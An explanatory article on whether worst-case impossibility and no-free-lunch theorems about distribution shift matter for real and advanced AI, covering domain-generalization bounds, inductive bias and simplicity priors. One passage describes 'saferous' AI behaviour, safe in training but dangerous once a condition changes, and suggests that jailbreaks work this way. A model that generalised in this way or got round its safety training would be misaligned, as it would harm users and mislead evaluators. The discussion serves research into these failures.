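# Whether worst-case impossibility theorems for distribution shift matter for real-world and advanced AI generalization

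## What distribution shift is and what the dispute is about

Distribution shift is any difference between the source of a machine-learning system's training examples and the source of the cases it meets in use. It occurs when a program trained to read scans at one hospital is used at another with different machines and patients, or when a language model encounters laws and software that did not exist when its training ended. Much of the mathematical theory of learning assumes that training examples and later cases come from the same source. Several theorems show that, without this assumption, no learning method can guarantee good results unless one assumes something else about how the old and new conditions are related. Researchers disagree about what this means in practice, and the disagreement has grown sharper as AI systems take on work in situations that nobody tested beforehand.

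### The basic terms

A distribution describes how probable each kind of example is. A system's training examples come from the training distribution, and the cases it is used on come from the deployment distribution, which papers also call the test or target distribution. For the hospital program, the training distribution includes the share of elderly patients, the make of the scanner, and how often a shadow of a certain shape turns out to be a tumour. Any of these can differ at another hospital.

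A domain is one setting with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one country. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) treat California and Texas as two domains. Using US census survey data for 2024, they trained simple models on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 Texans. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on people above the $50,000 line and its accuracy on people below it. A model that used about 100 columns of the data scored 87.5 percent on Californians left out of training and 86.8 percent on Texans. A model that used about 700 columns scored 87.6 percent in California and 77.3 percent in Texas. The California scores alone gave almost no reason to prefer one model over the other.

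A model's error rate on a distribution is the probability that it answers wrongly on a case drawn from that distribution. In symbols, err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], where h is the model and the input x and its correct answer y are drawn together from the distribution D. The same model can therefore have different error rates in California and Texas.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the correct answer to each input stays the same. An example would be if Texas had more truck drivers and fewer programmers than California, but people with the same job, schooling and working hours earned the same in both states. If the same person earns less in Texas, the correct answer has changed too, and Californian examples are misleading there no matter how many are collected. In the samples that Aaronson and his co-authors used, 48.2 percent of Californians and 44.4 percent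 of Texans earned more than the income threshold, and either kind of change could produce that gap. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) says the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

Standard training means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimization. It has good theoretical support as long as the two distributions coincide: theorems from the 1980s guarantee that a rule which fits enough examples, chosen from a set of rules that is not too rich, will also do well on fresh cases from the same source. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to a student who faces only the types of problem covered in class. Zhao puts the gap in one line. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the deployment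 distribution and f for the model. Then

err_Q(f) = err_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of moving from P to Q. The equation only defines Δ and sets no limit on it. The classical theorems limit the first term and are silent about the second. Zhao gives three ways for Δ to be large even when err_P is tiny: the new inputs lie where there were no training examples, the correct answers follow a different rule, or the model relies on a shortcut that worked only in training.

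Image classifiers often take a similar shortcut, telling water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), who discuss this example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask whether the learning algorithm is at fault or whether "water means water bird" is the best inference anyone could draw from the training photos alone. If it is the best inference, a better algorithm will not help, and someone has to supply more data or an assumption.

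### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues isolate the difficulty in a smaller example. Someone trains a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, on photos of cats and dogs until it does extremely well on them. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. The network then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. It might have learned the rule "cat or dog", or it might have learned "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red".

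| Photo | Top-left pixel | Answer under "cat or dog" | Answer under "cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

The training photos contain only the cases in the top two rows, where the rules agree. On yellow-pixel photos, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. The second rule is not hard for a network to express. If cat and dog are coded as 0 and 1, and red and yellow are too, the rule is the "exclusive or" of the two numbers, which Aaronson and colleagues judge nearly as easy to represent as the first rule. The shift is a covariate shift, the mild-looking kind, because cats remain cats whatever the colour of the pixel. It is an extreme one, though, since yellow-pixel photos go from never occurring to always occurring.

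Which of the two rules the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy problem to show how much a prediction can depend on this preference. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it turns 0 into. There are 19^16 rules that fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. Most people will nevertheless say 0, because "return the number unchanged" comes to mind at once. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, fits the observations just as well and turns 0 into 9. The preference for the first rule therefore comes from the person guessing, and a learning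 program also needs a preference that its training data doesn't supply.

Philosophers know this as the "new riddle of induction", which Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same evidence supports two conflicting predictions, that the first emerald examined after that date will be green and that it will be blue. The date in the definition does not disqualify "grue", because a language whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need the date to define "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman's own answer was that people favour "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. This describes the human preference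 but does not prove that it will keep working.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety by coining the word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but not in deployment, a developer who trains a system to give safe responses also trains it, on the same examples, to give saferous ones. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safety training, work by changing such a condition.

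At present, researchers mostly find out how a real network settles a choice like this only after training it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a standard object in algebra. Their solutions combine certain mathematical building blocks, and the blocks a network uses vary with the random numbers that start its training. More generally, Levine notes, two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on inputs unlike any they were trained on, depending on which algorithm each one learned.

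### Three claims that sound alike

Aaronson and colleagues write that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail in a case like that of the red-pixel classifier, but also that nothing rules out such a failure a priori. Both claims are right. Much of the dispute over the theorems comes from confusing statements like these, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

The claim that this system will fail is a prediction. To support it, someone has to know that the network learned the reversing rule or have seen it label yellow-pixel images of cats as dogs.

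"This system may fail" is more ambiguous. It can mean only that failure is possible, which is easily mistaken for the more useful claim that failure is likely enough to plan for. The evidence for the useful claim is how often similar systems have learned similar shortcuts and how often those shortcuts break in use. Hardly anyone would make that claim about the red pixel, but it is a sensible worry about a bird classifier moving to a new habitat, since classifiers have relied on the background before.

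"Nothing proved so far excludes failure" describes only what has been proved, and is equally compatible with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and with near certainty. It is true of the red-pixel classifier, even though most people would happily bet on that classifier working. It stops being true when someone adds an assumption strong enough to support a proof, such as that neither the correct rule nor the learned one depends on the pixel.

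The theorems at issue bear directly on the claim about proofs. A worst-case guarantee is a proved limit on error that holds for every deployment distribution in a stated set, and an impossibility theorem is a proof that no learner can have such a guarantee over that set. A better learning method therefore cannot provide one under the same assumptions. The theorem does not show that the system will fail, or even that failure is likely enough to plan for. It assigns no probability to failure, so it is a mistake to cite it as a reason to expect trouble. Examples of models that coped well with new conditions are evidence against a prediction of failure, but they do not refute the theorem.

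### The two positions

Some researchers hold that the theorems are correct but have almost no practical relevance, because their worst cases assume a world without structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue this about no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learner does well on all problems, or that all learners do equally well averaged over all problems. They argue that real data sets share a great deal of simple structure and that neural networks are biased toward such structure, so the limit does not apply. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume that, in real situations, any observation is equally possible at any point. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish hard learning problems from unfamiliar test cases, so their argument applies to distribution shift only by extension.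 The extended argument is that real shifts also have structure, and that the training data of a large model trained very broadly already includes something close to most of what the model will encounter.

The other group holds that every guarantee about performance under new conditions rests on an assumption, and that the theorems are valuable because they make that assumption explicit. Zhao argues that low training error carries over to deployment only under some stated relation between the training and deployment distributions, and that broad training data reduce the problem without removing it. Work on AI safety uses the same reasoning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout an AI system's training and different behaviour outside it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines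 tests in which people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. It describes safety evaluation as using test results to draw conclusions about deployment conditions that the test did not include.

The two groups are closer than their language suggests, since both accept that learning needs some inductive bias. They disagree about whether the necessary assumption is so mild and so widely true that one can safely leave it unstated.

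That question has no single answer for all systems, and answering it for a particular one takes several steps. The first is to establish exactly which guarantee the theorem rules out, and over which set of deployment distributions. The second is to ask whether the bad cases in its proof occur in a world as structured as ours, and to check the answer against how models have performed under real shifts. If a guarantee still seems worth having, someone must state an assumption that supports it, as Aaronson and colleagues do for rules that depend on only a few features of the input. If no assumption is defensible, the remaining option is to change the set-up, for example by letting the system decline to answer. These steps are needed before one can say what the theorems imply for advanced AI and compare that with how AI systems have behaved in new conditions.

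## Reading the theorem and what it rules out

The theorems that researchers cite in this dispute differ considerably, and one of the best known is not about distribution shift. Three questions help determine what a theorem implies for a particular system. Which deployment distributions does the theorem cover? Does the learner have only labelled training examples, or also cases from deployment? Does the conclusion hold on average over many problems, for at least one problem, or for the specific problem of interest?

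| Theorem | Deployment cases it covers | What the learner has | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging theorem | Inputs absent from the training data | Labelled training examples | On average over all possible answers |
| Textbook no-free-lunch theorem | Cases from the training distribution itself, which can be anything | A limited number of labelled examples | For each learner, some problem |
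| Indistinguishable pair | Cases whose correct answers differ between two worlds | The same evidence in both worlds | For each learner, one of the two worlds |
| Lower bounds for domains | New domains from the same source as the training domains | Labelled examples from several domains | For each learner, some family of domains |

None of the four has a conclusion about a particular problem.

### An average over every possible answer key

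Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes/no answers for all but three inputs, and it predicts yes, yes, no for those three. If nothing connects the unseen answers to the seen ones, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answer keys for the three.

| Answer key | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 |
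| no, no, yes | 0 |
| no, no, no | 1 |

The right-hand column adds up to 12, an average of 1.5 correct out of 3. Any other set of predictions gives the same numbers in a different order, because each unseen input has the answer "yes" in exactly half of the keys. This is the core of Wolpert's theorem in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996): every learner does as well on unseen inputs as a coin toss when its score is averaged over all possible answer keys.

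Letting the learner adjust as it goes does not help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing how it tasted on previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. All 128, including those that predict the past will continue and those that predict the reverse, make no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history.

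Wolpert's own, more provocative illustration compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on examples held back from its training and keeps the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that, across all possible answer keys, the total margin by which anti-cross-validation wins equals the total margin by which cross-validation wins.

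Two choices in the set-up produce this result. The first is to score the learner only on inputs it has not seen. Most learning theory counts the seen inputs too, and on that measure a learner that remembers its examples beats one that ignores them. Leaving out the seen inputs is like assuming a deployment distribution that doesn't overlap with the training data, so Wolpert's theorem is more relevant to distribution shift than its usual presentation suggests.

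The other choice is to give every answer key equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing justifies this weighting and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because the answers already seen then carry no information about the rest. They reject the popular summary that all learning algorithms are equivalent, but they accept that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation, so each one has an inductive bias that needs its own justification.

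Wolpert does not believe in the equal weighting either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes it as a tool for proving results about other weightings. Critics tend to miss his further point that showing real problems are not spread evenly over the possibilities does not, by itself, show which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that its inductive biases match the problems it meets. Someone who answers the theorem by saying that real data are simple therefore also has to argue that the learner favours the same sort of simplicity.

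### A hard problem for each learner

The version taught in most courses comes from the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. For any learner, and any number of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of drawing a training set that leads it to a rule with an error rate above 1/8. The conclusion is about one distribution for each learner, not an average over problems. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof with the same constants.

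The constants look odd, but they come from a short argument, which Sutherland (2024) sets out in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*. Pick 2m inputs and make them equally likely. The m training examples can cover at most half of them. Now fill in the answer key by tossing a coin for each input. On the inputs it has not seen, the learner is wrong half the time whatever it does, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the average over all answer keys is at least 1/4, then at least one key gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. Fix that key, and let p be the probability that the training set leads to an error above 1/8. Since the error can never exceed 1,

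1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. There is nothing special about these numbers. Asking for an error above 1/5 instead of 1/8 would, by the same steps, give a probability of at least 1/16.

In this theorem the training and deployment distributions are the same. The learner fails because it has seen too few examples, so people who cite the theorem as a result about distribution shift are citing the wrong one.

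The hard problem is also chosen after the learner and m, so the theorem does not produce a single problem that stays hard for a learner as m grows. For larger training sets, Sutherland proves a lower bound on the learner's worst-case error in terms of d, the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Once m exceeds d/2, the bound drops to (d − 1)/(32m), which is about 0.003 percent for d = 1,001 and a million examples. More data from the same source reduces this kind of difficulty, but not the next one.

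### Two worlds that look the same

The theorem that bears most directly on distribution shift has the simplest proof. It uses two possible worlds, A and B, with the same training distribution and the same distribution of deployment inputs. They differ only in the correct answers to the deployment inputs. If the answer to an input x is g(x) in world A, it is the opposite in world B. Yellow-pixel photos are an example, if the reversing rule is correct in one world and the plain rule in the other.

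The learner studies its training data and produces a rule h. For each deployment input, h(x) either equals g(x), in which case it is wrong in world B, or differs from g(x), in which case it is wrong in world A. It is never wrong in both or right in both. Therefore

err_A(h) + err_B(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ g(x)] + Pr[h(x) = g(x)] = 1,

and at least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more.

This leaves one gap, because the rule h depends on which training examples the learner drew, and the worse world might be A for some draws and B for others. But the training distribution is the same in both worlds, so any given set of training examples is as probable in A as in B. The learner's errors in the two worlds therefore still sum to 1 when averaged over the draws and over any random choices the learner makes. So there is one fixed world in which the learner's average error is at least 1/2, which completes the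 proof.

The theorem doesn't depend on the number of training examples, the size of the model or the amount of computing power. More examples from the training distribution wouldn't make the two worlds any easier to tell apart. The proof requires the learner to answer every case and the evidence to be the same in both worlds, but the correct answers don't have to differ everywhere. If the two worlds disagree on only a fraction q of deployment cases, every rule is wrong on each of those cases in one world or the other, so its error rates in the two worlds sum to at least q and one of them is at least q/2. If they disagree on 2 percent of cases, the guaranteed error rate in one of the worlds is therefore only at least 1 percent, which may be harmless in a photo album but unacceptable in a system that doses drugs.

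A coin toss has an expected error of 1/2 in both of the original worlds, so the theorem rules out any guarantee better than a coin toss. A learner can still have a low error in the world it actually faces. If its inductive bias leads it to pick g, it will make no mistakes in world A but get everything wrong in world B, although the training data gives it no reason to pick g.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether several kinds of extra information that researchers had relied on would break the tie. The learner has labelled training examples and unlabelled cases from deployment. It can also rely on the shift being a covariate shift and on the training and deployment inputs having similar distributions.

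Their illustration amounts to twelve points in a row, numbered from 0 to 11. The six odd points are the training inputs, all with the correct answer 0, and the six even points are the deployment inputs, all with the correct answer 1. Since no point belongs to both groups, no input changes its answer and the shift counts as a covariate shift. The groups are also hard to tell apart by location, because any unbroken stretch of the row contains at most one more point from one group than from the other. The share of training points in it therefore differs from the share of deployment points by at most 1/6.

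Now consider threshold rules, which answer 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right. If k training points lie to the left of the cut-off, the rule gets those k wrong. Either k or k + 1 deployment points lie to the left as well, and the rule gets the remaining deployment points wrong. The two error rates therefore add up to 1 or to 5/6, and never to less. A threshold that is right on all the training points is wrong on at least five of the six deployment points. (The paper's formulas give 2/23 where the exact figure is 1/6 and 21/23 where it is 5/6, and are right only up to constant factors.)

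Ben-David and colleagues then add a second world in which the even points have the answer 0. The learner cannot distinguish the two worlds, because the unlabelled deployment cases and all the other information available to the learner are the same in both. So however many labelled and unlabelled examples it receives, in one of the worlds its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Using the unlabelled deployment inputs can even do harm. A popular method gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble them. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0, and every deployment input lies above 0.9. The best threshold rule for the training data answers 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only above 0.9. Standard training picks this rule and answers 0 on every deployment input, while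 reweighting favours the training examples above 0.9 and so answers 1. Reweighting is therefore always right if the training answers still hold in deployment, but if they have flipped, it is always wrong and standard training is always right. The unlabelled inputs do not show whether the answers have flipped.

If only two worlds are possible and they disagree everywhere, one correct label from deployment shows which is real. Larger families of worlds are harder to tell apart, and a few labels may help very little. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider a diagnostic program that learns from several data-rich hospitals and then serves a rural population, with no assumption about how the two are related. They note that an absolute guarantee is impossible because the hospitals could all be alike and the rural population quite different. They therefore require only that the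 program do about as well on the rural population as the worst of the rules that the hospital data failed to eliminate. Even for this lower target, a labelled rural sample reduces the number of hospital examples needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, until the sample is nearly large enough to learn from without the hospitals.

### What more training domains can achieve

In many applications, the developer has data from several domains and expects to encounter others of the same general kind. In a common model of this situation, the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one source, as if someone had picked hospitals at random from a national list. This assumption about how training and deployment are related is strong enough to make some guarantees possible. The theorems for this setting give lower bounds on what those guarantees require.

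Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a paper they revised in 2024, ask how far any method could improve on standard training. They measure excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best rule in the set that the learner chooses from, averaged over domains. With n training domains and m examples from each, and assuming covariate shift between domains, the excess error of standard training is at most of the order of

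1/√(mn) + 1/√n

for typical sets of rules. They then prove that the worst-case excess error of every other method shrinks no faster. Another method can win by a constant factor in the worst case, but not by more.

The second term does not contain m. With 25 domains it is 1/√25 = 0.2, up to a constant, whether each domain contributes a hundred examples or a million. This is because each domain in the proof's hard problems consists of one repeated case, so additional examples are copies of the first. Gouk and colleagues also find that standard training is close to the best possible under the added restriction that domains lie within a fixed distance of one another. When all domains contain the same cases, at frequencies that differ by a limited factor, the second term disappears as long as the set of rules includes the correct one, and a large amount of data from a single domain can be enough.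 Standard training is still close to the best possible in this setting.

Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problem in a broad set may be one that nobody meets in practice, and they study the narrower sets partly for that reason. The objection still has some force, since real hospitals do not see the same patient a million times. Their result explains why we should not expect a method that uses no special knowledge of the problem to beat standard training everywhere. It does not rule out improvements from a method built on a true fact about the domains at hand.

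Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, remove the limit on data within each domain altogether. Their learner knows everything about each of its E training domains. There are s possible inputs, and a number h between 0 and 1 describes how consistently the domains lean towards one answer. Even so, for any learner there is a family of domains on which its excess error is at least

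c × min( (s − 1)/(Eh), √((s − 1)/E) ),

where c is a fixed constant that the theorem does not specify. When the domains are inconsistent and h is small, the square root applies, and halving this minimum takes four times as many domains. When they are consistent, it takes twice as many. By this standard, common test collections are thin: the seven data sets in DomainBed, a widely used benchmark, have between three and six domains each.

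The same paper reports an experiment with handwritten digits coloured red or green. How well colour predicts the label varies between domains. In the test domain colour is uninformative, and because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, no rule can expect to score above 75 percent. Standard training scored 67.0 percent with 4 training domains, 71.4 percent with 6 and 74.4 percent with 192. The gap to 75 percent shrank about thirteenfold as the number of domains grew 48-fold, a rate between the two in the formula. This is encouraging for the theory, but the problem is artificial and the theorem concerns only the worst family of domains.

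Both of these bounds average the error over domains, and a different measure can reverse the conclusion about standard training. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, look for a rule that does acceptably on nearly every domain. In their example, one rule has 30 percent error on every domain, and another has no errors on half of the domains and 50 percent error on the other half. Standard training picks the second because its average error is only 25 percent, but if the domains are hospitals, its predictions are no better than chance for patients in half of them. Choosing the rule with the lowest error on its worst training domain avoids this.

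The number of domains needed for this stricter goal depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which, however the set is split into two groups, some available rule does well on every domain in the first group and badly on every domain in the second. If this dimension is 10 and the developer will tolerate failure on 1 percent of domains, the worst case requires on the order of 10/0.01 = 1,000 training domains, ignoring constants and logarithms, and few medical studies have data from that many hospitals.

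### Common misreadings

The textbook theorem proves that a bad case exists, and the most common mistake is to conclude that failure is likely. Its figure of 1/7 is the chance of drawing an unlucky training set given the worst answer key for that learner, but it is easily misread as a 14 percent chance of failure overall. Someone who put the odds of meeting that answer key at one in a million could accept the proof and still expect the learner to work.

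Sutherland discusses a recent example of the same mistake. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues used a theorem about computational difficulty to argue that human-like AI is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Sutherland reads the theorem as implying, under a standard assumption in computer science, that every efficient learning algorithm has some patterns of behaviour it cannot learn efficiently. Other patterns are trivial to learn, such as replying "banana please" to everything. The theorem does not show which group human behaviour belongs to.

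Even if every learner fails on some problem, there may be no single problem on which every learner fails. In the textbook theorem, the problem on which one learner fails has a perfect rule, and a different learner with the right bias would find it. The indistinguishable pair is a stronger obstacle, because every learner fails in at least one of the same two worlds. But each world on its own is easy for a learner that favours the right answer.

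Specialists also overstate what these theorems show. Wang and colleagues write that their theorem predicts that future algorithms will fail on test sets with very few domains, such as the coloured digits with only two training domains. But a lower bound for the worst family of domains, with an unspecified constant, cannot predict a score on one particular data set. Existing algorithms do score no better than chance on that test, and a shortage of domains is a plausible cause, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments, not from the theorem.

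The opposite error is to dismiss a theorem because its best-known example is contrived. Nobody collects data in which training and deployment points alternate along a line, but the proof for the indistinguishable pair requires only two worlds that fit the same evidence and differ in deployment. Such pairs can arise without anyone designing them, as when water birds are photographed only on water.

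## Asking whether the bad cases occur in a structured world

People who call the impossibility theorems vacuous can accept that bad cases exist. They argue that if a learner exploits the order in our world, its failures in all other worlds don't matter.

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter use ravens to make the argument in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Suppose every raven ever seen was black. Under the premise behind the averaging theorem, the next raven is as likely to be white, or half black and half white, as it is to be black. They replace that premise with two assumptions: the world has structure, and a learner should pick the simplest theory that fits its observations. They argue that these assumptions are enough to prove that learning works, without specifying in advance what kind of structure the world has. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on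 AI safety, applies the same reasoning to general AI, which only has to perform well in our universe.

### Measuring structure

Testing the argument requires a measure of structure, usually Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string in some fixed programming language. A very short program can print a million zeros, while printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results.

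A counting argument shows how rare structure is among random strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs with at most n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1,

and each program produces at most one string. So the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is below 2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k). For k = 10 that is 1 in 512. For k = 100 it is 2^(−99), or about 1 in 6 × 10^29, and the length of the string makes no difference. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of text. Anyone who can shorten a file by that much, counting the program that restores it, can safely conclude that it did not come from coin tosses.

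Real data pass this test easily. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompression program. They calculate that a random file of the original size would have a probability below 10^(−1,292,913,987) of compressing that much. When they shuffled the data first, it compressed only to 836.7 megabytes, so a wasteful file format does not explain all of the compression.

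For a learner that predicts answers, the more relevant question is whether the answers have structure once the inputs are known. A trained classifier can show that they do. If a sender and a receiver both have the same million photos, sending a yes/no label for each photo takes a million bits without compression. If they also share a classifier that gives a probability for each label, the sender can use short codes for expected labels and long codes for surprising ones, so that a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the classifier is always 90 percent confident and is right nine times in ten, a label takes 0.15 bits when the classifier is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.47 bits, so the labels take about 469,000 bits in total. The sender also has to transmit the classifier. If that takes 100,000 bits, the total is 569,000 bits, which is 431,000 fewer than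 without compression. If the labels were coin tosses, the probability of shortening the message this much would be at most about 2^(−431,000).

Goldblum and his co-authors compressed labels this way using networks trained on tabular datasets and two standard image datasets. The labels shrank well below their uncompressed length on most of the tabular datasets and on both image datasets.

They also turned the reasoning around to get a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose someone assigns n labels at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

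average cost per label in bits ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier and c is a small constant. A classifier of 100,000 bits cannot get the cost of a million random yes/no labels much below 0.9 bits each. With 100 million labels the limit is about 0.999, against 1 for pure guessing. A network can still memorize random labels, but only by growing about as long as the list. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the failure that Wolpert's average leaves implicit: nothing much shorter than random labels describes them, so there is nothing to learn.

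### Whether networks favour the same structure

A learner has to favour the same kind of structure as the data has, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested what kind neural networks favour. They began with a deliberate mismatch, turning each column of a table into a pixel and giving the resulting images to convolutional networks, which are image models that look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring columns of a table have no comparable relationship.

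A standard theorem helps to explain why. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on fresh cases ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of a compressed version of the network and n is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits and learned from 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.083 at 95 percent confidence, however many parameters the network had before compression. For the convolutional networks on tables, this limit came close to the error that the researchers measured. A general preference for simple rules thus accounts for most of their success.

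The same group then tested language models on sequences generated by small arithmetic formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned each sequence a probability that fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller versions did.

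Even untrained models have a bias toward simplicity. The researchers set the parameters of GPT-2, an earlier model, at random and had it generate strings of ten binary symbols. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest block whose repetition gives the string. Repetitive strings appeared far more often than they would by chance. Training has a much larger effect. In another test, with strings of 100 symbols, the average complexity was 98.36 for coin tosses, about 98.0 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. An untrained model can make a few very simple strings much more common while barely changing the average. But the gap suggests that most of a trained model's bias toward simplicity comes from its training data, which matters when the model is later used on different data.

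In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025), who also worked on the study with Goldblum, draws on such results to recommend learners that can represent almost any rule but have a "soft" preference for simple ones. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher terms when the data follow a complicated curve. In his tests on three curves, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial at every training-set size. Wilson reads the field's recent history in the same way. Researchers have moved from hand-built methods for each domain to one type of network, the transformer, for nearly everything, even though the no-free-lunch theorems were usually taken to mean that each kind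 of problem needs its own specialized learner.

This is a strong case against using Wolpert's average as a practical objection to machine learning. Real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible answer keys, and networks are biased towards the kinds of problems that occur.

### Two simple worlds

The case is weaker against distribution shift, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate matter, because the "fresh cases" in the error formula above are new draws from the training distribution. For the classifier that saw only photos with a red corner pixel, the plain rule and the reversing rule both make no training errors. If the plain rule takes 1,000 bits and the reversing rule 1,010, then after 50,000 photos the formula limits their error to 8.3 and 8.4 percent respectively. These limits apply only to photos with a red pixel, so they don't cover yellow-pixel photos,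 where the rules disagree.

A defender of the vacuity argument can reply that shifts have structure too, and that the preference for simplicity should cover the whole world, including the part the learner hasn't seen. The standard method gives each possible rule a prior weight of 2^(−length). A world in which coin tosses decide the answers to 1,000 yellow-pixel photos takes about 1,000 extra bits to describe, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^1000. This makes the weight of nearly every answer key in Wolpert's average negligible.

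However, a highly structured world can still belong to an indistinguishable pair, because the pair needs only one rival world, and that rival can have a short description. For example, "Reverse every answer if the pixel is not red" adds only one instruction to the description of the original world. Both worlds in the twelve-point example of Ben-David and colleagues are also very simple, even though the example looks contrived. In one the answer is always 0, and in the other it is 1 at the even points.

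The protection from the prior then depends on a small difference in length between the two rules. If the reversing rule is one bit longer than the plain rule, the prior favours the plain rule by 2 to 1. If it is ten bits longer, the odds are 1,024 to 1. More red-pixel photos would not change these odds. If these were the only two candidates and the prior were accurate, a bet on the plain rule would lose one time in three with a one-bit difference and one time in 1,025 with a ten-bit difference.

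The size of the difference is also unclear. In a language that has to spell out which of a million pixels to check, the reversing rule needs about 20 extra bits for the pixel's position, which makes the odds against it about a million to one. The rule may need only an extra bit or two in a language that already has a word for the colour of that corner. Aaronson and colleagues point out that one could even set up a learner for which the reversing rule is natural and "cat or dog" is complicated. Goodman made the same point with "grue", but about vocabulary rather than program length.

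The standard reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A program in one general-purpose language can run in any other with a translator, so a string's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the translator's length. For the Amazon reviews, even a translator of a few thousand bits is negligible next to hundreds of megabytes. But when two rules are only ten bits apart, a difference of a few hundred bits between languages could reverse their order. Real data are therefore compressible in any reasonable language, but which of two short rules is simpler may depend on the language.

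### When the shortcut is the simpler rule

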